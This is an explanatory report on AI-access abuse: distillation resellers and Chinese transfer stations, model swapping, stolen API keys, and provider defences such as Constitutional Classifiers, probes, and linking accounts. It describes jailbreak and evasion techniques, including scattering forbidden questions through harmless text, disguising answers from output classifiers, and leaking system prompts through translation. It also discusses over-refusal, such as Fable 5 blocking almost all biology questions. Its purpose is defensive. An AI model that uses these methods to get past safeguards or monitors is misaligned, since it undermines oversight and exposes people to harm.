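The largest network that Anthropic has described belonged to a commercial reseller and managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic calls such networks "hydra clusters". They spread requests over Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude, so they have no single point of failure, and they replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. The reseller's network also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so an investigator who opened one account would have found a jumble of ordinary tasks. Providers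 therefore try to link accounts instead of judging each by itself.

Some fraudsters get accounts through legitimate discounts, such as those for students, when providers don't reliably check who qualifies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and startups, and that it had strengthened its checks on all three.

### China's transfer stations

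The resellers have a large market in China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude and OpenAI's API is not directly available. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to any company more than half owned by companies based in places it doesn't support, which closed off a route through foreign subsidiaries.

Chinese developers call a reseller's service a transfer station. Qian explains that it is a server outside China that accepts a customer's request, sends it to Anthropic from one of the reseller's accounts and passes back the answer. To use it, the customer changes one address in their programming tool and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Resellers advertise openly, and public lists rank them by price and reliability. The resellers usually operate without the registration that Chinese law requires for AI services, but the authorities seldom punish the small ones.

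Few participants run the whole business. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, while others supply foreign phone numbers or payment cards. The transfer station buys from them and spreads customers' requests over the accounts. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale from the station and sell it to individuals. If a provider shuts down one transfer station, that station's suppliers and customers can move to another, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

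The usual price is 1 yuan, about 14 cents, for tokens that would cost a dollar from Anthropic. Qian describes several ways to offer such a discount:

- Resellers register many accounts to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API users. At the illustrative prices, each account would pay for about 60 of the script's programming tasks.
- They buy other people's unused quota, or misuse corporate and educational discounts.
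- They divide a flat-rate plan among several customers.
- They use accounts that someone has paid for with stolen cards, which cost the reseller next to nothing.

The advertised price can also be misleading. Providers discount repeated text only when they can recognise it from an earlier request, so a transfer station that keeps switching accounts loses the discount, and its customers pay full price for more tokens. Qian notes that some resellers may also inflate token counts deliberately, though outsiders can't easily tell.

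Resellers may earn more from their customers' conversations with the model than from the fees. A programmer's log contains real tasks, the model's work and often evidence of whether the result was correct, all useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. Qian, whose account draws on public discussions and informal conversations, could not verify how common this is.

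Anthropic's September report later gave this suspicion some support. In it, Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying such logs and says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect conversations for training. The choice of models is consistent with that, but also with a business that sold only what Chinese customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

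### Paying for one model and getting another

A customer of a transfer station can't see which model answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these resellers supply the models they sell. The researchers first searched the code that accompanies academic papers, and found the addresses of 17 resellers across 187 papers. Fifteen of the resellers were run by individuals who did not properly identify themselves. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

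The researchers then audited three popular resellers and tested the same eight models through each, 24 combinations in all. Their main method was *fingerprinting*, sending a model a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller claimed to be selling. In another three, the match was correct but unusually loose.

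Errors in the method are unlikely to explain this. When Zhang and colleagues tried fingerprinting on servers they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

Only six of the eleven mismatches resembled a weaker model than the one ordered. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, and one reseller's GPT-4o mini matched a small version of Qwen. Two resellers apparently answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model. But four mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to cheat customers would have no reason to do that, so careless configuration or confusion between closely related models seems more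 likely. The remaining mismatch resembled a particular version of the DeepSeek model being sold.

Zhang and colleagues audited three resellers and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 percent on a set of medical exam questions through each of them, compared with 84 percent through Google. The model's fingerprint matched the genuine one at all three, but Qian cites the drop as evidence of widespread model swapping and gives the number of audited resellers as 17. The resellers may have cut answers short or turned off the model's reasoning. Their scores were so similar that they may share a supplier or a setting, but the study could not establish the cause.

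Either way, the customer gets something worse than the model they ordered. This can also harm people who never used a reseller. Of the 187 papers, 116 had passed peer review, and some may report results for GPT-5 that came from a different model.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that a company's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the company's expense. Security firms call this *LLMjacking*, after cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

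Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes incidents that its security business, Mandiant, handled. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. $100,000 would pay for about 1.2 million programming tasks at 8.4 cents each, or 14 a second for a whole day. These companies' losses were serious enough that they called in specialists, so a typical loss is probably smaller.

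Thieves find keys that developers leave in public code or in programs that run in visitors' browsers, and they collect passwords that employees enter on fake login pages. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for keys and passwords. In the incidents Google studied, thieves most often started with stolen credentials for a company's cloud account. They then used that account's permissions to look for more credentials or create new ones, so replacing one key may not lock them out.

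There is now a market for stolen model access. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM Mixers" that pool stolen access and resell it. Google expects criminals to prefer stealing model access to cryptojacking. Techzine reports that one large campaign resold access at 40 to 60 percent below retail, though many transfer stations charge less than that.

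The best-documented legal response concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group's members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They bypassed the services' safeguards and sold access, along with instructions for making harmful content. Buyers used the access to create sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

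Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Suspected members responded by emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft gives no figure for the losses. The author of one email claimed that a service run by the group had more than 3,500 users and might have stolen millions from Azure, but the author was accusing others and offered no records to support the claim.

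Stolen keys also hide the user's identity. Anthropic reports that criminals it links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys while breaking into companies' systems. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the traffic would at first have seemed to come from the key's owner.

A spending limit on the key is the simplest protection. If the shop normally spends $18 a day and the provider rejects anything above $50, a thief can cost it at most $50 a day, though the assistant will stop working once the limit is reached. A large company whose use varies from day to day has to set a much higher limit, which lets a thief spend more.

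### Fraud and ordinary demand

Many people who buy from resellers want the same things as any other customer. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the users of transfer stations, and says she reaches Claude from mainland China through a VPN that makes her connection appear to come from Singapore. In April 2026 Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world. Disguised Chinese traffic may account for part of that, but Singapore also has many technology companies and wealthy professionals.

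Uren relies on Qian's account to argue that this broad group of users finances the market and that logs for distillation are a by-product. If so, the market would survive even if every Chinese AI developer stopped copying Claude. Uren therefore expects American action against resellers to have little effect and thinks pressure on particular companies, such as Alibaba, is more promising.

Ways around a regional block differ in whom they harm. A programmer in Shanghai who uses a VPN and pays full price breaks Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic still gets paid. It may consider the sale harmful anyway, because its stated reason for the block is national security. When several people share a subscription, the provider bears the cost. When someone uses a stolen key or payment card, the cost falls on a person who had no part in the transaction.

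Someone who buys from a transfer station usually can't know which of these they are paying for. A discount of 86 percent ought to make them suspicious, but shared plans and free credits could explain some of it without any theft. Anthropic says the resellers' accounts come from false identities, fake or stolen cards and stolen keys, while Qian lists mostly milder methods and says the share of stolen cards is difficult to verify. Anthropic is better placed to know because it can see which payments fail, but it has not published a breakdown.

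Blocking access raises the price of ways around the block, which attracts more people to sell them. Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. Providers' checks may have made accounts harder to supply, but growing demand would also raise the price.

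## Checking requests and answers one conversation at a time

To catch a harmful request or answer, a company has to examine the text itself, because a rate limit applies equally to a customer who asks about boots and one who asks about poisons. The company can check the text at several points between the customer's message and the reply.

### From the message to the reply

The first check is usually an *input classifier*, which runs on the customer's message and often the conversation so far. If it blocks the message, the shop doesn't pay for an answer. But it runs before the model answers, so it misses innocent-looking questions that lead to harmful answers. It also misses an instruction planted in a product review, unless the shop runs it on retrieved text too. Customers wait slightly longer if the model starts only after the check has finished. At the illustrative prices used earlier,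 a support chat with 1,500 tokens of input costs 0.9 cents. A classifier that costs a twentieth as much per token would add about 0.02 cents, or 2.5 percent.

The message then reaches the model, whose training is itself a check. Providers train models to refuse some requests and to rank instructions by source, an approach OpenAI researchers described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text from tools and documents. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn some of this ranking even from data not designed to teach it, because the answers in training conversations almost always obey the system prompt.

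The model sees the whole hidden context, and its training adds no separate step that would make the answer slower or more expensive. But the model sometimes ranks instructions wrongly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give the user's request more weight than the system prompt that forbids it. The ranking also depends on correct labels. If a developer pastes customer reviews into the system message, the model will tend to treat any instructions in the reviews as the developer's. The ranking also doesn't help when the system prompt has no rule on a subject, because the user's request then doesn't conflict with anything.

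When the model calls a tool, ordinary code can check the call, as with the permission checks on order lookups. The code receives the function, the values and the customer's login but not the conversation. The check usually takes far less time than the model takes to write. Limits on tools can't stop the model from writing an insult, which requires no tool, or from issuing a refund that is within the limits but based on a false story. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents and giving each only the privileges it needs.

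An *output classifier* takes the answer as input, and sometimes the question as well. It can catch a swear word however the customer provoked it, but it may miss a false promise about refunds that sounds just like a true one. It needs about as much computation as the input classifier if it also processes the question. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the classifier checks a 300-token answer only once it is finished, the customer sees nothing for six seconds. Checking the answer as the model writes it avoids the wait, but the customer may already have read the beginning by the time the classifier stops the rest.

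The last check is human review. Staff can look up records and recognise a joke, but they are too slow to approve every reply, so they mostly review flagged conversations afterwards. At two minutes per conversation, one person can review 240 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing conversations helps the company correct its classifiers, but it can't undo an answer that a customer has already seen. It also means employees read customers' messages. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate new attacks and reduce false positives, and says it logs all human access to the data.

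### How Anthropic trains and runs its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier in unusual detail. Anthropic built them to stop people from using *jailbreaks*, requests written to get past a model's safeguards, to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worried most about *universal* jailbreaks, single methods that work on nearly every question in a field.

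The classifier's training examples start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explanations of the properties of household chemicals are permitted, and instructions for purifying restricted chemicals are forbidden. A model without safety training writes and answers questions in every category, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods to them, and a model invents further attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless text. The classifier needs the permitted categories to learn to distinguish legitimate chemistry explanations from instructions for making weapons.

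The output classifier is a language model with an extra component that produces a harm score after every token. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let pₖ be the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. Training minimises

L = λ · L_next + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

where BCE(y, p) is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets its weight.

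The software permanently stops an answer once a score passes the threshold, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Training on this running maximum from the start can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then affects the correction. The researchers therefore begin with each token's own score and gradually move to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

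To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many pairs of values for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the system could wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of single-message requests. For longer conversations, its refusal rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than that of the model alone. A third limit, of 5 percentage points, applied to OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse.

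The resulting system cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so the net increase was about 19 refusals.

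The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype of the classifiers, which people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept. Anthropic's later summary mentions one universal jailbreak found through a bug bounty programme.

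### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which never saw the question, didn't recognise it. These attacks also made the model less capable. In tests of two of them, Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. The wide gap between these scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

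The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50 percent more computation. They then put a *linear probe* in front of it, a lighter check that computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activity. The model already produces that activity while writing, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example with open models, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion.

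A harmful answer can begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple training method would teach the probe to suspect those too. The researchers first average its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger it. They then weight the error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s in the answer, and τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. A harmless opening with a low score gets little weight, even if the answer later turns harmful. A confident false alarm gets a lot, because in use it would cut off a legitimate answer.

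In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The decision then depends on a combined score:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Testers attacked each design that Cunningham and colleagues compared. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

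| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's added compute at about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7 percent. This is the clearest gain of the new design. The gain in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 percent with the original system to 0.05 percent, but the researchers' own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent, which would make the drop about a third. These rates include justified refusals, so wrongful refusals may be rarer.

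The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the original design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The counts also cannot be compared with the 4.4 percent from 2025, which is a success rate on a fixed set of attacks. No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some against the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and much effort.

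The newer Claude Opus 5 also uses a probe that passes suspicious requests to a second check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### What carries over to brand rules and private data

A shop could use the same method to write a constitution for its brand. The constitution might allow customers to swear and to complain about late parcels, but forbid the assistant from using insults or promising discounts. A model could then write thousands of examples of permitted and forbidden messages. The probe is harder to copy, because a company that buys access to a model through an API can't see the model's internal activity.

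The security results carry over less well to protecting a brand, because making a weapon takes many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their best attacker had a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process required detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot needs only one bad answer, so the same defence would fail to protect a brand 60 percent of the time.

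Whether a reply leaks private data can depend on who receives it. A reply containing Ben's address is harmless if Ben is the user, but the same reply would be a leak if sent to Ana. A classifier given only the conversation can't distinguish these cases, but a permission check can use the login.

Secrets with fixed wording, such as passwords, are easier to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used application code to check answers before delivering them. A developer who knows the exact secret can search for it, but can't list every way to paraphrase a confidential policy. The five-word filter for system prompts,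 for example, failed when attackers asked for translations.

A deploying company also can't assume that the provider's classifiers cover its concerns. Anthropic, for example, writes that it does not intend to prevent people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, and it publishes its own system prompts.

### When most of the people flagged are innocent

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are abusive. A classifier that catches 95 percent of abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate ones would flag 950 abusive requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Only 8.7 percent of the 10,949 flagged requests would be abusive.

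In general, if π is the share of requests that are abusive, c the share of abuse the classifier catches and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

If 1 request in 100 were abusive, 91 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Testing a classifier on a set that is half attacks therefore does little to predict how many innocent customers it will flag in a shop's chat.

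A second check of only the 10,950 flagged requests can remove many of these errors. It might, for example, confirm 90 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the legitimate ones. But if it resembles the first classifier too closely, it may make the same mistakes and wrongly confirm half of the legitimate ones.

| Check | Abusive requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
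|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| With a second check that makes different errors | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| With a second check that makes similar errors | 855 | 5,000 | 15% |

The second check also lets 95 more abusive requests through, but it makes human review more practical. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 365 hours to go through the first classifier's flags and 45 hours for the 1,355 that remain in the middle row.

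The company can catch some of the missed abuse by making the first check more sensitive, since a flag there only leads to a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces this two-stage arrangement to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negative examples. In Cunningham and colleagues' design with two classifiers, the first used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Together they used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 percent, of the computation needed to run the second on everything.

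The other remedy is to respond more mildly to flagged requests. The first classifier alone flags about 10.5 legitimate requests for every abusive one. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if stopping one abusive request does more good than 10.5 wrongful refusals do harm. If a milder response does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful refusal and still prevents the abuse, the good it does has to outweigh the harm of only about one wrongful refusal.

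For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sends flagged requests to a weaker model and tells the user. At launch, it reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch. A weaker model is a sensible substitute when the danger comes from the stronger model's knowledge. It would not help a shop much in enforcing brand rules, because a weaker model can still generate insults about the company and may be easier to manipulate into doing so. The shop could instead give a fixed answer or offer to pass the customer to staff.

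Even a mild response to flagged requests can make a model less useful if the classifier is too broad. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93 to 56 percent with its safeguards active. On a test of work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself, while the weaker model that received the diverted tasks passed 17.6 percent of them. The overall score was 22.0 percent, so diverting tasks lowered it only slightly.

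Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose and calls them a "safety margin". The American restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more routine programming. Anthropic also found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the retraining inconvenienced honest programmers for a security benefit that may have been small.

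Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either false positives or missed dangerous requests but increases the other, whereas better training examples can reduce both. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. The next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks.

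Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. In a statement that Willison quoted, it explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. It then apologised, called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and let users see when they were switched to a weaker model. Honest users need to know when they are getting a worse answer, even though attackers can learn from the same notice.

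### How to test a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found near-zero success rates for attackers. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees how well it works, keeps the best attempts and revises them. Testing a defence against a fixed list of old attacks can't measure its resistance to an adaptive attacker, and developers may have trained the defence on very similar examples.

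A convincing test therefore uses both human testers and software, and gives them a description of the defence, many attempts and feedback on each one. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, their automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while their human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. If the attackers fail, the result shows only that these attackers did not find a way through in the time they had. The developer should report the hours and attempts along with the success rate. It should also report the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a classifier can block every attack by refusing every request.

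The test also has to cover the whole product. In the bounty programme that tested Anthropic's early prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Grading can also go wrong, as Sharma and colleagues found when some testers earned high marks with very long answers that mentioned many of the expected facts but weren't especially useful. Someone has to read a sample of the "successful" attacks to check whether the answers would help anyone.

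Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when testing detectors, the detector's confidence score. A visitor to a shop's chat normally sees only the answer or a refusal. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and didn't measure how much effort and computing power that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Many people who try to make a support assistant swear are unsophisticated, so a company should measure how many casual attempts succeed as well as how long a determined expert needs. A simple filter may stop most casual attempts but delay an expert only briefly.

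### Several layers, and what gets through all of them

If an input classifier misses 5 percent of abusive requests, an output classifier misses 10 percent, and their errors are independent, only 0.5 percent get past both. Sharma and colleagues found a similar benefit from layers on a sample of the prompts their testers had written. Attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time against a model with only its own safety training, 2 percent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with an output classifier added as well.

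In this arrangement either classifier can block a request, so wrongful refusals add up. Two classifiers that each refuse 0.1 percent of legitimate requests will together refuse up to 0.2 percent. In the 10-million-request example, the company acted only when both checks agreed, so the second check reduced wrongful refusals but let more abuse through.

The calculation of missed abuse also depends on independence. The general formula is

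P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If every disguise that gets past the first classifier also gets past the second, the last term is 1 and the combined miss rate stays at 5 percent. This could plausibly happen when a company trains both classifiers on the same examples. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that improving one kind of detector brings diminishing returns, because a detector that scores 10 percent better on a fixed test is usually not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It recommends adding signals that work in different ways, such as where a text came from or whether different models disagree about it. An attacker would then have to defeat all the signals at once, which should be harder, though how much harder depends on whether one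 change to the attack affects several of them.

Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that combining detectors with different mechanisms helps stop attacks. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all three learned from much the same data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

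Layers are most independent when they use different information. A cleverly worded request for Ben's address might get past the input classifier, the model's training and the output classifier, all of which rely on text. It would still fail the database's permission check, which uses Ana's login. A shop has no equivalent safeguard against a rude poem, because every automated check on the poem has to rely on its wording.

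## Detecting and stopping misuse across many accounts

A provider that checks one conversation at a time will miss a campaign made up entirely of acceptable requests. Asking Claude to repair a faulty program and explain the repair is acceptable, even if 3,500 people do it on the same day. But the 3,500 accounts look like a coordinated campaign if they all put the same paragraph of instructions before the task, never ask about anything else and keep up the same pace all night.

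The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, warns in an issue brief that the common methods of collecting answers for distillation all have harmless uses too. A provider therefore can't recognise copying from the type of request alone. It also has to look at who is sending the requests and consider them as a whole.

### Collecting the signals

The provider starts with records it already has, such as payment details, network addresses, and the timing and wording of requests. In February, Anthropic reported that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing. Alibaba's software put the same instruction in every request, according to Anthropic's September report. Alibaba wanted all the answers in one format for training, but text repeated across thousands of accounts is easy to search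 for.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to compare each subscriber's use with the price of the plan, and to watch for new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately. Most new users try a few things first. The agencies also warn that some third-party services automatically hide user information before passing requests on. The provider sees the service's network address and payment details instead of the user's, so it has to rely on the timing and content of the requests.

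Detecting misuse across many accounts requires keeping data about customers who have done nothing wrong. Some businesses have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their conversations, which also appeals to people who misuse the models. Anthropic lists abuse of such agreements among the ways state-linked researchers evaded its controls.

### Linking accounts, and a false link

Suppose one operator runs 10,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts. Two accounts chosen at random will both belong to that operator about one time in a million. Each signal the two accounts share raises those odds:

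odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × …

Here r is the share of same-operator pairs that have the signal in common, divided by the share of unrelated pairs that do. The figures below are invented.

| Signal in common | Same operator | Unrelated | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Network address | 10% | 1 in 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Opening instruction | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 |
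| Active hours | 60% | 1 in 20 | 12 |

Accounts A and B share a card and an opening instruction. Multiplying the ratios for these signals gives 40 million, which raises the odds that the accounts belong together from one in a million to 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent. This ignores signals that differ, which would lower the odds somewhat. Accounts B and C share an address, an opening instruction and active hours, which gives odds of 48 to 1. A and C share only the instruction, which gives a less than 0.1 percent chance that they belong together. Because both are linked to B, the provider can still put all three in one cluster.

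The formula gives a wrong result for two students at the same university. Their requests leave the campus through one network address, both use an opening instruction that their lecturer gave the whole class, and both work in the evening before a deadline. They share the same three signals as B and C, so the formula again gives 98 percent.

The calculation treats the three signals as independent, but a single course explains all of them. The ratio for the address is also an average over all addresses, most of which serve a few people. If 20,000 honest students use this one, a match there provides almost no evidence. Setting that ratio to 1 lowers the probability to about 1 percent, which is still too high because the shared instruction also comes from the course.

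A different error is to treat a correct link between accounts as evidence of misuse. Forty programmers who share a company card, a network address and a standard prompt will get a very high linkage score. The link is correct because one company runs all the accounts, but that company is an ordinary customer. A link shows only that accounts belong together, so identifying misuse also requires evidence of what they do.

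Residential proxies also cause false links. If a fraudster's traffic passes through a family's home connection, the family's account shares an IP address with the fraudulent ones. A single link can place innocent people in a cluster of thousands of accounts, so a careful provider would require at least two links with different explanations before adding an account.

### Scoring the cluster and finding out who is behind it

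Once a provider has grouped accounts into a cluster, it can judge their combined behaviour. According to Anthropic, Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in a campaign to collect Claude's reasoning. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the part of the operation that cleaned up the results. Spread evenly, that is an unremarkable 280 or so a day per account, but about 77,000 a day across the cluster, all for the same narrow job.

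A high volume of requests on a narrow subject is not enough to identify misuse. A hospital testing a model on 50,000 medical questions also sends many similar requests, though normally from its own account. Disposable email addresses, false names and a supply of replacements for banned accounts are harder to explain innocently, so they should count for more in the score than the number of requests.

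The provider still has to work out who the operator is, and the operator may be a reseller with many customers. Anthropic describes one account, created with a random email address shortly before use, that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

When accounts share a signal that may link them, checking whether ordinary users share it too helps investigators judge how much it means. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, investigators looking into covert influence campaigns found that accounts from two groups on X had quoted the same post within a few hours. They checked every other account that had quoted it, and all of them appeared to be fake too. If ordinary users had also quoted the post, the overlap could have been a coincidence.

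Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. Closing a whole network at once gives the operator less chance to learn which accounts went undetected, but the copying continues during the investigation.

### What each response does to the wrong person

The mildest response is to slow the accounts down. A provider can do this on weak evidence, because it is easy to reverse and an honest customer affected by mistake only has to wait. It also requires no new personal data. But it does little to stop an operator with spare accounts, so it is mainly useful for limiting damage during an investigation.

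Identity checks are more intrusive. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. An honest customer can dispel the suspicion this way, but has to give an identity document to a company that may also hold their private conversations. Someone without an acceptable document loses access. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the check, although people who use a VPN for privacy are more likely to look suspicious.

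The checks make accounts more expensive to replace. At 860 requests a day for five days, a $5 account adds about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each request. If checks raised the price of an account to $50, the account would add 1.2 cents per request. If the provider also closed accounts after one day instead of five, that would rise to 5.8 cents. The provider charges 8.4 cents for the programming task from the earlier examples, and a reseller charging 14 percent of that price receives 1.2 cents. The two measures together could therefore make the reseller unprofitable, even if neither would stop a wealthy laboratory. They would do much less against stolen API keys, which belong to companies that may already have passed every check.

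A mistaken ban does more harm, especially to a business whose product depends on the model, but the customer at least knows about it and can complain. If the account belongs to a company whose API key was stolen, replacing the key is better than a ban, which would punish the victim.

The American agencies propose that providers alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them, which removes even the chance to complain. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes, which are milder than inserting mistakes: shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. Suspected copiers who knew about the measure could find a way around it, but the agencies do want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

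Now that the advice is public, SecureWorld points out, legitimate heavy users may wonder whether their answers are being altered. This could damage trust even among people the provider never flagged. Exempting researchers would not fully solve the problem for them, because some buy access as ordinary customers to see what ordinary customers get.

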